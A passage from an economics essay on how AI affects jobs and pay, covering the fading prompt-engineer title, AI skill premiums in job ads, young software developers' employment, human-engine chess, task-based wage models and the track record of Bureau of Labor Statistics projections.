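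Some of the pay was probably scarcity rent. Anthropic wrote in its ad, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, that the job was "a bit hard to hire for" because the field was arguably less than two years old. People close to the technology also doubted that the job would last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2022 that prompt engineering would be over within five years, according to *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025).

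Job seekers' interest in prompt engineering rose and fell within months. *Prompt Engineering Jobs Are Obsolete in 2025* (Morgan, 2025) reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million US searches in January 2023 to 144 in April, then settled at 20 to 30. These figures don't measure how many jobs were available, and there may never have been many. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, told Fore that the title had not taken off as some people hoped.

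The best count of prompt engineering jobs is in *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025). On April 7, 2025, they collected LinkedIn ads from 60 countries for prompt engineers and four established jobs: data engineer, data analyst, data scientist and machine learning engineer. After removing duplicates, they had 20,662 ads, of which 72 were for prompt engineers. Their counts for the five jobs add up to more than 20,662, but prompt engineers are less than 0.4% of either total.

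Vu and Oppenlaender think prompt engineering jobs were probably close to their peak in April 2025, because people still wrote most prompts by hand. This is doubtful, since people also wrote them by hand in 2023, when the publicity was greatest, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for that year. A 2023 McKinsey survey, which Morgan cites, found that 7% of organizations using AI had hired prompt engineers, though some respondents may have counted staff with other titles who wrote prompts. The job was probably never common, but the evidence for when it peaked is weak.

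### Why the job faded

One explanation is that models became better at handling plain requests. By 2025 they could cope with spelling mistakes and vague wording, and could ask the user for missing details, so employers had less reason to pay someone for knowing the right phrase. Standardization also let coachmen become chauffeurs without a mechanic's training. But it doesn't explain why employers asked for the skill more often. US ads that listed prompt engineering as a skill numbered 1,400 in 2023, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025). They rose to 6,152 in 2024 and 22,227 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also uses Lightcast's job ad data.

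The growth better fits the view that other jobs absorbed the skill. According to TechSpot, Shrivastava found that employers usually folded it into roles such as machine learning engineer or automation architect. Jim Fowler, the technology chief at the insurer Nationwide, described it as "a capability within a job title." Vu and Oppenlaender's data also fit this view, since prompt engineering came up 285 times as a skill in ads for the four established jobs and only 47 times in ads for prompt engineers. It was still a niche requirement in 2025, when the 22,227 ads that mentioned it were about one in 45 of the US ads that mentioned any AI skill.

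Some accounts add that AI can now write its own prompts. TechRepublic's *Forget Prompt Engineering* attributes this view to Microsoft, but its examples are follow-up questions and requests for feedback, which are ways of handling a vague request. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, do write and refine prompts. Vu and Oppenlaender date the everyday use of agents to late 2025, when "prompt engineer" was already a rare job title. Agents may stop the job from coming back, but they came into everyday use too late to explain its decline.

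The job most resembles the webmaster's among the historical cases. The webmaster's simpler tasks went to easier tools, and the harder ones went to people with other titles. The 72 ads from 2025 suggest that the remaining jobs had become more technical. Python, a programming language, came up 33 times, and employers also wanted people who could test AI systems and connect them to company software. The job also resembles that of the 1950s coder, which existed mostly as an idea about how employers would divide up programming.

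The pay premium for prompt engineering would probably have shrunk as more people learned it, even if models had not improved. The skill did not take long to learn, and free courses soon appeared. At Nationwide, prompt engineering was one of the most popular courses in a training program open to every employee. There seems to be no pay data series for prompt engineers, so it is unclear how far their pay fell. In July 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute was still advertising for a senior prompt engineer at £65,000 to £135,000.

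### The premium on AI skills in job ads

The advertised premium on AI skills in general rose while the title faded. In *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026) studied a random sample of ten million US job ads from 2018 to 2025. They counted an ad as an AI ad if it asked for at least one of 279 skills on a list that Lightcast maintains. These ads made up 1–1.5% of the total before late 2022 and nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025.

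The researchers estimated the premium with a regression on advertised salaries, like the one Autor and colleagues used for new job titles, controlling for industry, state, date and the education and experience the employer asked for. The premium moved up and down before late 2022, then rose steadily to almost 0.3, which the researchers describe as almost 30%. If the regression used the logarithm of salary, as their other wage equations do, 0.3 is a premium of about 35%.

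The comparison does not control for occupation. Suppose a bank advertises for a machine learning engineer at $180,000 and a compliance officer at $130,000, and requires a bachelor's degree and five years' experience for both. The regression treats the two jobs as comparable, so the whole $50,000 gap counts toward the AI premium. Some of that gap may reflect only that engineers earn more than compliance officers, even in jobs that don't involve AI.

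Before late 2022 the premium was about 15–20% in small, large and S&P 500 firms alike. It then rose in all three groups, but most in small and medium-sized firms, where it approached 30%. One possible reason, according to Castaneda and colleagues, is that an AI job may differ more from the other jobs at a small firm than from those at a large one. The premium for all firms together is about as high as that of the highest group, perhaps partly because S&P 500 firms, where about 7% of ads now ask for AI skills, also tend to pay more for other jobs.

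Other estimates are lower. Castaneda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bone and others that put the premium at roughly 23%, more than for a master's degree. They also cite Garcia-Lazaro and others, who found premiums of about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in British job ads and 5.8% for digital skills within the same role. These studies cover different places and skills, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But closer comparisons generally give smaller premiums, as they did for new job titles.

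Estimates of the share of job ads that are for AI also vary. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) gives 2.5% of US ads for 2025, compared with nearly 3.5% in Castaneda and colleagues' study. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since the first figure covers the whole year and the second covers the end of a year in which the share was rising fast.

A premium that rises while the number of ads triples fits the early stage of a boom, when demand grows faster than the supply of skilled people. Handloom weavers' pay rose in this way in the late 1790s. But the ads do not show how many people have the skill, so they cannot by themselves confirm that demand outgrew supply. The mix of AI ads also changed after 2022, so the average premium could have risen without any single skill becoming better paid.

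Demand for the simplest AI skills may be falling. Walla's *Everyone Learned to Write Prompts* (2026), a Hebrew news story, describes an October 2026 report by Workday, a company that sells personnel software. The report found that demand for basic AI skills in job ads had fallen by 25% within months, while demand for people who could do real work with AI was rising sharply. Workday has a commercial interest in the subject. The fall in ads could also mean that employers now take basic skills for granted, but even then fewer of them would be paying extra for those skills.

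### What a worker gains by learning the skill

The premium advertised for AI skills can overstate how much learning to use AI raises a person's pay. Suppose ads for analysts offer $80,000 without AI skills and $104,000 with them, a premium of 30%. Of the $24,000 difference, $10,000 might pay for other skills that the same employers want, such as Python. Another $6,000 might exist because those employers pay all their staff well. That leaves $8,000, or 10%, for the AI skill.

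Even the $8,000 goes only to someone who gets one of the jobs. If an analyst who learns the skill has a one-in-four chance of being hired within a year, the expected gain at the end of that year is $2,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of training. An analyst who stays with the same employer may get no extra pay. Only about 36% of the ads in Castaneda and colleagues' sample gave a salary, and advertised salaries may differ from what employers finally pay.

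A hiring experiment provides better evidence on the chance of getting the job. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) generated CVs that either did not mention AI skills, listed them without proof, or included a certificate from a company, a professional body or a university. Because the researchers decided which CVs had the skills, a higher interview rate cannot be due to more able people choosing to learn them.

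For most applicants, proof of the skill added little. CVs with a company certificate had about a 64% chance of an interview, only slightly higher than for CVs that claimed the skill without proof. The large exception was office assistants without a university education, whose chance rose by up to 25 percentage points with a university certificate. The experiment measured interviews, so it does not show whether the applicants would have earned more. If an unproven claim works nearly as well as a certificate, other applicants can easily make the same claim, and the advantage may shrink as they do.

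The strongest test would compare the same people's pay before and after they learned an AI skill, as researchers could do for new work using the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Payroll and career records make this possible in principle, but the main studies to use them since 2022 have followed employment and hiring, so we learn more from them about who has a job than about how much a skill adds to pay.

### AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers

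AI engineers build software products that use AI models. LinkedIn ranked AI engineer as the fastest-growing role in its 2026 list, according to *The Job Title That Didn't Exist Two Years Ago* (Thompson, 2026). The job title is more than two years old, however. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a study of 367 Dutch job ads from 2018 to 2021 in which employers used "AI engineer" for three different jobs: building models, building software, and both. A comparison of AI engineers' pay in 2021 and 2026 would therefore partly compare different kinds of work.

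The skills employers want from people who build AI systems change quickly. According to Stanford HAI, US job ads mentioning "agentic AI" (systems built from agents) rose from 151 in 2024 to 16,541 in 2025. Ads mentioning "context engineering," a newer term for choosing what information a model receives, rose from 9 to 703. Anyone who specialized in chatbots in 2023 would have had to learn a lot by 2025 to stay in demand.

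On this evidence, AI engineers most resemble programmers, whose title survived because it covered many kinds of work and whose tasks changed as tools improved. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a new title can grow quickly for a few years and still disappear. Separate pay figures for AI engineers are hard to find. The premium of almost 30% covers them together with marketing and finance staff who use AI.

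Reports on hiring in 2026 differ. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. In November, however, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled and that the biggest boom in AI hiring was outside software. Its data covered openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and records of job changes for 124 million professionals. The findings could both be right, since many software developers work for banks, hospitals and other employers outside the technology industry.

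A forward-deployed engineer works closely with a client to fit an AI system to the client's data, software and routines. There seem to be no reliable public figures on what this job pays, so any estimate of its premium would be a guess. There is some evidence that fitting AI systems to clients is a bottleneck. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI, 88% of organizations used AI in at least one part of their business, but even in the areas where AI agents were most common, such as IT, about two-thirds or more did not use them.

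If firms want agents but lack people who can install them, engineers who can should earn a premium for the same reason that weavers did when they turned cheap yarn into cloth. But the survey results would be the same if firms were simply cautious, and caution would not raise pay. It is also unclear how long the job will last. Clients' systems vary as much as the old buildings that keep electricians in work, which should sustain demand for these engineers, but the job could shrink, as simple website building did, if suppliers agree on standard ways to connect AI to business software.

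### People paid to train and grade models

AI companies also pay people, including lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial specialists, to write example answers, score models' responses and design tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) finds a mean pay premium of about 15–25% in data on more than 1,000 such professionals from micro1, a company that recruits them for this work.

Premiums varied widely around the average. Graders in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarcity of credentials earned 35–50% more than ordinary professional work paid, while those on routine tasks earned almost no premium. The data come from a single company with an interest in showing that expert work is valuable, and they leave out the many people who label data without professional credentials.

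The lack of a premium on routine tasks is what we would expect if many people already have the skill, as with telegraphy once the schools had spread. But the premium on routine grading may have been close to zero from the start. The micro1 figures are an average for one period, and showing that the premium fell would take several years of data on the same tasks.

Data annotators, who label training data for AI companies, were near the top of LinkedIn's 2026 list of growing jobs. Growth in employment would not protect their pay, just as it did not protect the handloom weavers' pay. Much of the work comes in projects, so they could lose income even if their hourly rate held steady, as happened to Flash specialists.

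### Young software developers

The clearest payroll evidence since 2022 concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers by age and by how exposed their occupations were to AI. According to Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, they reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% since ChatGPT's release. Employment was steady or rising among older workers and in less exposed jobs such as home health care.

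A year later the gap had grown to 19%, according to *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found no general loss of jobs. A gap between two groups can also be larger than the share of jobs lost. If employment of young people falls from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 111 elsewhere, the gap is 19% even though only 10% of the exposed jobs were lost. Tech Times UK reports a 20% fall in employment among young software developers.

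The dispute is over how much of this pattern is due to AI. The three economists call their findings descriptive and do not present them as estimates of AI's effect. The pattern weakens when they account for education, so part of it could reflect a poor job market for graduates in general. Some of the differences between AI-exposed jobs and other jobs began before generative AI. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys, perhaps because ADP's clients are not typical employers. However, some government records do show a similar pattern.

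The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Layoffs in the industry were heavy in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT spread. Firms often shrink by hiring fewer beginners, so young people would probably have lost the most even without AI. The decline in customer service is harder to explain this way, because many of those jobs are outside the technology industry.

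A single cut in hiring can produce a gap that grows for years rather than fading, so the gap's growth from 13% to 19% may not be strong evidence that AI is the cause. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 every year and all of them stay, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. It then permanently cuts hiring to 81 a year.

| Years after the cut | Workers aged 22–25 | Fall from the start |
|---|---|---|
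| 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | 381 | about 5% |
| 2 | 362 | about 10% |
| 3 | 343 | about 14% |
| 4 | 324 | 19% |

The fall grows every year for four years, although the firm cut its hiring only once. It then stops growing because everyone in the age group has joined since the cut. If the real gap keeps widening well beyond 2026, a single correction after the pandemic will become a much less likely explanation. Readers can check this on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the ADP data. For now, AI is probably part of the cause, but the payroll data do not show how large a part.

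Of the historical cases, young developers most resemble people who might have become telephone operators or printers but reached working age after employers had stopped recruiting. The would-be operators found other jobs, but it is too early to know whether young developers will. Young people might also be avoiding software because they expect AI to take over the work, in which case junior jobs should pay an obsolescence rent. The listings suggest otherwise, since senior and AI-related roles have led the growth, but figures on junior pay and applications would be a better test.

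If firms keep hiring few people in their early twenties, developers with ten years' experience will be scarcer in the 2030s, which could raise their pay even if there is less work for them.

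## How long people stay useful beside improving AI

A shortage of experienced developers in the 2030s would raise their pay only if employers still needed their experience by then. That was a safe assumption in most of the historical cases. A printer who learned the linotype at 25 could work on it until retirement. Even learners who joined the bottle factories in 1902 had about four years before an attachment began to replace the presser. A machine that took over one task often increased demand for another that only people could do, as spinning machines did for weavers.

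AI may break both patterns. A new model can come out before someone has learned to work with the old one, and it may also do the task that people still had to do with the old one.

Suppose a skill takes six months to learn and then pays an extra $500 a month. If it stays useful for two years from the day someone starts learning, that person collects the extra pay for 18 months, or $9,000. If it stays useful for only eight months, they collect $1,000. If better teaching cut the learning time to one month, they would collect $3,500 from the eight-month skill.

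METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some evidence on how much a new model changes the work. In this pilot, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Anthropic had released the models about four months apart, and few people could get 1.8 times faster in four months through practice alone. The pilot covered a single task, and it measured what the newer model added but did not measure what the people contributed.

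Pay data give an early clue about which experience keeps its value. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares earnings from 2018 to June 2026 in American occupations in the top and bottom quarters for exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release, the extra pay for each year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points in the exposed jobs, relative to the others. It had been 7.5 log points, so a four-year degree now adds about 28 log points instead of 30.

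The change in the value of experience depends on career stage. For someone three years into a career in an exposed job, another year of experience now adds 0.26 log points more than before. At fifteen years the difference is close to zero, and at 25 years another year adds 0.12 log points less. The three economists explain this by dividing experience into judgment, which becomes more valuable when AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, and routines tied to older tools, which become less valuable. They found no such break when they repeated the test using the start of the pandemic as the break date.

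These changes are small, and the earnings survey does not record which tools people know. Employers also hired fewer young people into exposed jobs over the same period, which could explain some of the shift. Still, a late-career loss is consistent with old routines going out of date faster than people could replace them.

### Human and engine in chess

Chess is a useful case because every game has a result and the machines kept improving. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, so in that small sample the computers had erased his advantage.

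In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary machines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs to look deeper into the right positions. For a time, this new skill, distinct from playing chess well, made up for a weakness in the engines.

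The evidence that the advantage lasted is weaker. *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (Kelly, 2014) reports that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42. Those totals mean little unless we know how many of each entered. If there were 20 teams and 10 lone engines, the engines won more games each. In a similar event in 2017, the Ultimate Challenge, Zor finished first and was reported to be a pure engine.

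Correspondence chess provides another test, since players have days for each move and may use engines. Anyone can play the engine's choice, so a person who improves on it should win games. In recent world championship finals, the great majority of games have been draws. That suggests people add little, but it could also mean that chess is a draw when both sides play very well, so even a real contribution would rarely change the result.

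Draws also make a small advantage hard to detect. If a person with an engine wins 6% of games against the engine alone, loses 4% and draws the rest, their average score is 51%. It would take about 1,000 games to tell that from 50% with reasonable confidence, far more than one team plays in a tournament.

People also disagree about what counts as an engine playing alone, because somebody still chooses its hardware, version and book of opening moves. That human role has since shrunk. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the engine Stockfish by 28 wins to none in 100 games without a book of human openings. Critics objected that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, but strong engines no longer depended on people for opening ideas.

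A skilled operator probably gave a chess engine a real advantage in 2005, but by the late 2010s any advantage was too small to measure reliably. People therefore stayed useful beside engines for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for twenty. They could stay useful for longer in other jobs, since chess doesn't involve working out what a client wants. The period could also be shorter, because far more money now goes into improving AI than ever went into chess engines.

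### How much AI work still needs a person

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also reports that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from start to finish.

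The 88% is a share of changes, and it can stay high even if people work far fewer hours. Suppose a team used to put ten hours of human work into each of 100 changes, or 1,000 hours in all. AI now makes 12 of them alone, and a person spends half an hour steering each of the other 88. People are still involved in 88% of changes but work only 44 hours. The team would have to make about 23 times as many changes to keep everyone as busy as before. Pay would then depend on whether that half hour requires years of experience or only clicking "approve."

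A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two accounts could both be true, since AI could do much of the work while another step, such as waiting for training runs to finish, still limits the speed of progress.

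A METR team found a larger effect at Anthropic, a rival lab. The team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

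A lab can double its pace with more people or with fewer, so even a precise estimate of the speedup would not settle how much human work remains. The kind of work that remains is a little clearer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on interviews with ten researchers and engineers about how scientists will validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and its title calls validation a new bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab. People may therefore be needed next to check ideas and run physical experiments. But software can take over some of the checking. A proof checker can verify a mathematical argument line by line, though no program can verify the safety of a new drug that way.

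### New tasks, and old tasks that more people can do

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives the standard argument that people will keep finding work. If machines do 40 of 100 tasks, people do the other 60, and buyers spend the same on each, people receive 60% of all income. If machines take over ten more tasks, people's share drops to 50%. If inventors then create ten new tasks for people that replace ten old ones done by machines, the share returns to 60%.

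People's pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If automating the ten tasks also doubled total income, people's new 50% share would be worth 67% more than their old 60% share. New tasks may also keep arriving, because in the model automation makes labor cheaper relative to machines, which increases the reward for inventing tasks that use labor.

The record since the Second World War supports this only in part. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the same two economists estimated that new tasks raised the demand for labor about as fast as automation reduced it from 1947 to 1987, but offset only about half of automation's effect from 1987 to 2017, when automation sped up. They inferred both rates from changes in labor's share of income within industries, because nobody counts tasks directly. Autor and colleagues note that labor's share of American income has fallen by about six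 percentage points since the early 2000s.

Autor and colleagues also describe an opposing view, which they call task encroachment and trace to the economist Daniel Susskind, that machines can take on more and more tasks until labor's share approaches zero. They reply that new work has historically required expertise that nobody had used in production before, which is why it could earn a premium. This explains why people have done new tasks first, but it does not guarantee that they will when machines can also acquire new expertise.

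Autor (2024) suggests in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI could also let people with moderate training make decisions that now require an expert, much as nurse practitioners do some work once reserved for doctors. More people could then do well-paid work, although experts would lose some of the extra pay they earn because their skills are scarce. Autor and Thompson (2025) qualify this in *Expertise*, arguing that automating the easy part of a job tends to raise pay because the people who remain need more skill, while automating the hard part lets in newcomers and lowers pay.

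Althoff and Reichardt combine these effects in a model where AI can speed up, automate or simplify tasks. Suppose an expert takes six hours to draft a report and four to check it, while a beginner takes nine hours to draft it and six to check it. In the table, AI changes only the drafting.

| What AI does to drafting | Expert's total hours | Beginner's total hours | Beginner's extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
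| Nothing | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Halves the time for both | 7 | 10.5 | 50% |
| Automates it | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Simplifies it, so that both need six hours | 10 | 12 | 20% |

Speed and automation make both workers more productive but leave the expert just as far ahead, whereas simplification closes much of the gap. In Althoff and Reichardt's scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28% and the ratio of high earners' pay to low earners' pay falls by 24%. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, as expected when a job becomes easier to enter.

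The average gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3% after allowing for the cost of adopting AI. In the model, people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so simplifying tasks also means they learn less over time. Each occupation has a fixed list of tasks, so the model cannot show whether new ones would appear.

### When only a few tasks are left

Other economists concentrate on the tasks that AI has not yet taken over. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a mistake in any one spoils the whole. In their model, a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time to do the others well.

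Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has eight hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so a worker who spends two hours on each task produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Then a free machine becomes available that can do any task at a fixed quality. The table assumes that the machine does three tasks and the worker spends all eight hours on the fourth.

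| Machine's quality | Output of the machine alone | Output with the worker | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 1,728 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,401 | 2,744 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The last column is the most an employer would pay for the worker. It grows ninefold as the machine's quality rises from 2 to 6, then falls to zero by 8. Gans and Goldfarb stress the rise, concluding that the share of tasks AI can do exaggerates the threat to a job because each automated task makes the remaining ones more valuable. The same arithmetic implies that a worker's pay can be near its highest shortly before the machine can do the job without them.

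Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In a version of the model with tasks that substitute poorly for one another,

Y = 1 ÷ Σ (sᵢ / xᵢ)

where Y is total output, xᵢ is how much of task i the economy produces, and sᵢ is that task's initial share of spending. All x start at 1. If AI increases a third of tasks tenfold, output rises by 43%. If it makes them unlimited, output rises by only 50%, because the other two-thirds hold it back. In the tenfold case, spending on the automated third falls from 33% to about 5% of the total, and the rest goes to the tasks that are still scarce.

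Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens as machines take on increasingly complex tasks. The answer depends on how fast automation advances relative to growth in the number of machines. In a simplified version of their model, making one unit of a product requires 100 tasks, each of which takes one worker or one machine a day. There are 100 workers, and each unit is worth $10,000.

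| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Units made per day | Daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | $100 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.25 | $125 |
| 30 | 50 | 1.43 | $143 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.50 | $100 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.00 | $200 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.00 | $100 |

Pay rises at first because workers are scarce and some machines are idle. When machines can do 50 tasks but there are only 50 machines, some workers have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition brings workers' pay down to what a machine earns. Building more machines makes workers scarce again, and pay doubles. Once machines can do everything, workers are never scarce, however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but collapse if those tasks run out. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the building of machines.

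*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from the last row of the table, an economy in which computing can do every valuable task. Pay there tends toward the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. If machines in the example become twice as productive, each earns $200 a day and a worker still earns $100, because half a machine can now replace a worker. With 9,900 of the original machines, a worker would also earn $100, but workers together would receive only 1% of all income.

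Pay returns to where it started rather than falling to zero. But someone who trained for the last human tasks, at $200 a day, would lose half their income. Pay could also fall below $100 if workers and machines competed for something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Suh find that such scarcity can deepen the fall in wages.

Restrepo allows that people may keep some work even then, provided the economy can grow without it. Chess may be an example, since audiences still pay to watch grandmasters whom any good engine could beat.

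### Where the models part

Most of these models would agree about what happens if AI can do a given set of tasks and no more. They part over what happens to that set, and in particular over how long a new task stays with people. In the simplest case,

H = a × (L − T)

where H is the number of new tasks that people are doing at any time, a is how many new tasks appear each year, T is how many years it takes to learn one, and L is how many years pass before employers can get AI to do it more cheaply. With ten new tasks a year, one year to learn each and twenty years before AI catches up, people have 190 new tasks to do. If AI catches up after two years, they have ten. The economy would have to invent 190 tasks a year to make up the difference.

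In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks restore the demand for labor because L is long enough to matter. Restrepo's later paper assumes that L is finite for every task and follows the economy until L has run out for all of them. Gans, Goldfarb and Jones mostly describe the time in between, when people still do some tasks and AI has made those tasks more valuable. An economy could pass through these stages in turn, and a worker's prospects depend on how quickly it does. Rules also affect L, as they did for flight engineers.

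Experts disagree about L even for AI research, the work they know best. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject. It describes some observers who see the labs' current use of AI as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Researchers could measure L directly as the time between a new task's first appearance in job ads and the point when AI can do it reliably for less than a person costs. Building AI agents is a good task to track because ads mentioning it were rare in 2024. A short L across many such tasks would favor Restrepo's and Susskind's side of the argument, while a long L would favor Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

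Trials like METR's could show how fast the human contribution shrinks if they also tested AI working alone. Suppose one model scores 50 alone and 70 with a person, and its successor scores 80 alone and 85 with a person. People are more productive with the new model, but they add only 5 points instead of 20. Pay for the tasks people still do would be another check. If those tasks limit overall output and AI cannot yet do them, their pay and hours should both rise as AI takes over the steps around them.

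Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which makes such tests harder to run. The labs hold the most useful records, which show how many human hours go into each improvement. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, and a lab could give the same reason for keeping those hours private.

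## How to use the historical cases in a forecast

Nobody has yet measured how long people keep doing new tasks when AI can learn them too, so a forecast for an AI job has to rely on older evidence. It makes sense to start with how accurate past job forecasts were, because that shows how far to trust a new one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first numerical projections for the 1960s. It now projects how many people each industry will employ, then multiplies that number by each occupation's share of the industry's workers. In 2019 flight attendants made up 25.8% of workers at scheduled airlines, according to *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020). If the bureau expected the airlines to employ 500,000 people and the share to stay the same, it would project 129,000 flight attendants.

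New technology changes these shares, and the bureau has struggled to predict how. Carey and Kasunic (1982), in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, checked the bureau's 1970 to 1980 projections for 64 occupations and found an average error of 22.4%. Assuming that every industry would keep its 1970 mix of occupations would have given an average error of 22.9%, so the analysts' work on the changing mix reduced the error by only 0.5 percentage points.

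Declines were much harder to foresee than growth. Of the 46 occupations that grew, the bureau got the direction wrong for only two. Of the 18 that shrank, it projected a decline for six and underestimated the fall in five of those. For the sixth, compositors and typesetters, it projected the actual number of jobs, 165,000. The table lists some of the larger misses from several periods.

| Job | Period | Projected change | Actual change |
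|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 1970–80 | up 14% | down 29% |
| Psychologists | 1970–80 | up 69% | up 219% |
| Typists and word processors | 1984–95 | up about 4% | down 28% |
| Computer programmers | 1984–95 | up 78% | up 27% |
| Telemarketers | 2010–20 | up 7% | down by almost half |

The bureau's forecast for programmers failed. It expected cheaper, easier-to-use computers to increase demand for programmers, but the same improvements let computer users, other specialists and software take over tasks that only programmers had done before.

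*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) found that the bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time, despite better data and methods. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that its projections for 2014–24 got the direction of change right for 86% of broad occupational groups. The projections put about 10% of workers in the wrong detailed occupation, compared with about 11% for a simple model that kept each occupation's share of total employment fixed.

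The Bureau of Labor Statistics also tends to expect too little change. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that it has understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but the number grew by 553%. It generally adjusts its projections for AI conservatively, and only where there is convincing evidence of a change. That is reasonable for an official agency, but its projections will probably miss both the fastest growth and the fastest declines.

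### Keypunch and computer operators

BLS's *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974) tried to forecast several jobs that computers had recently created. Bureau staff interviewed seven leading computer manufacturers and visited firms that used computers. They found that computer staff were a major cost for users, which gave manufacturers a strong incentive to design equipment that did the staff's work.

The bureau expected the number of keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, to fall from 300,000 in 1970 to 235,000 in 1980, because people would enter data at terminals instead. It expected the number of computer operators, who ran the machines, to rise from 150,000 to 275,000.

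Computer operators did even better for a while. Their number nearly tripled between 1972 and 1982, according to *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986). Hunt and Hunt saw that microcomputers might end the growth, since people operate the ones on their desks themselves. But they could not tell whether small computers would replace the large central ones or add to them.

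The bureau next projected growth of about 45% between 1984 and 1995, but actual growth was 11%. By the early 2000s there were only about 182,000 computer operators, and the bureau expected the number to keep falling. Definitions changed over time, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

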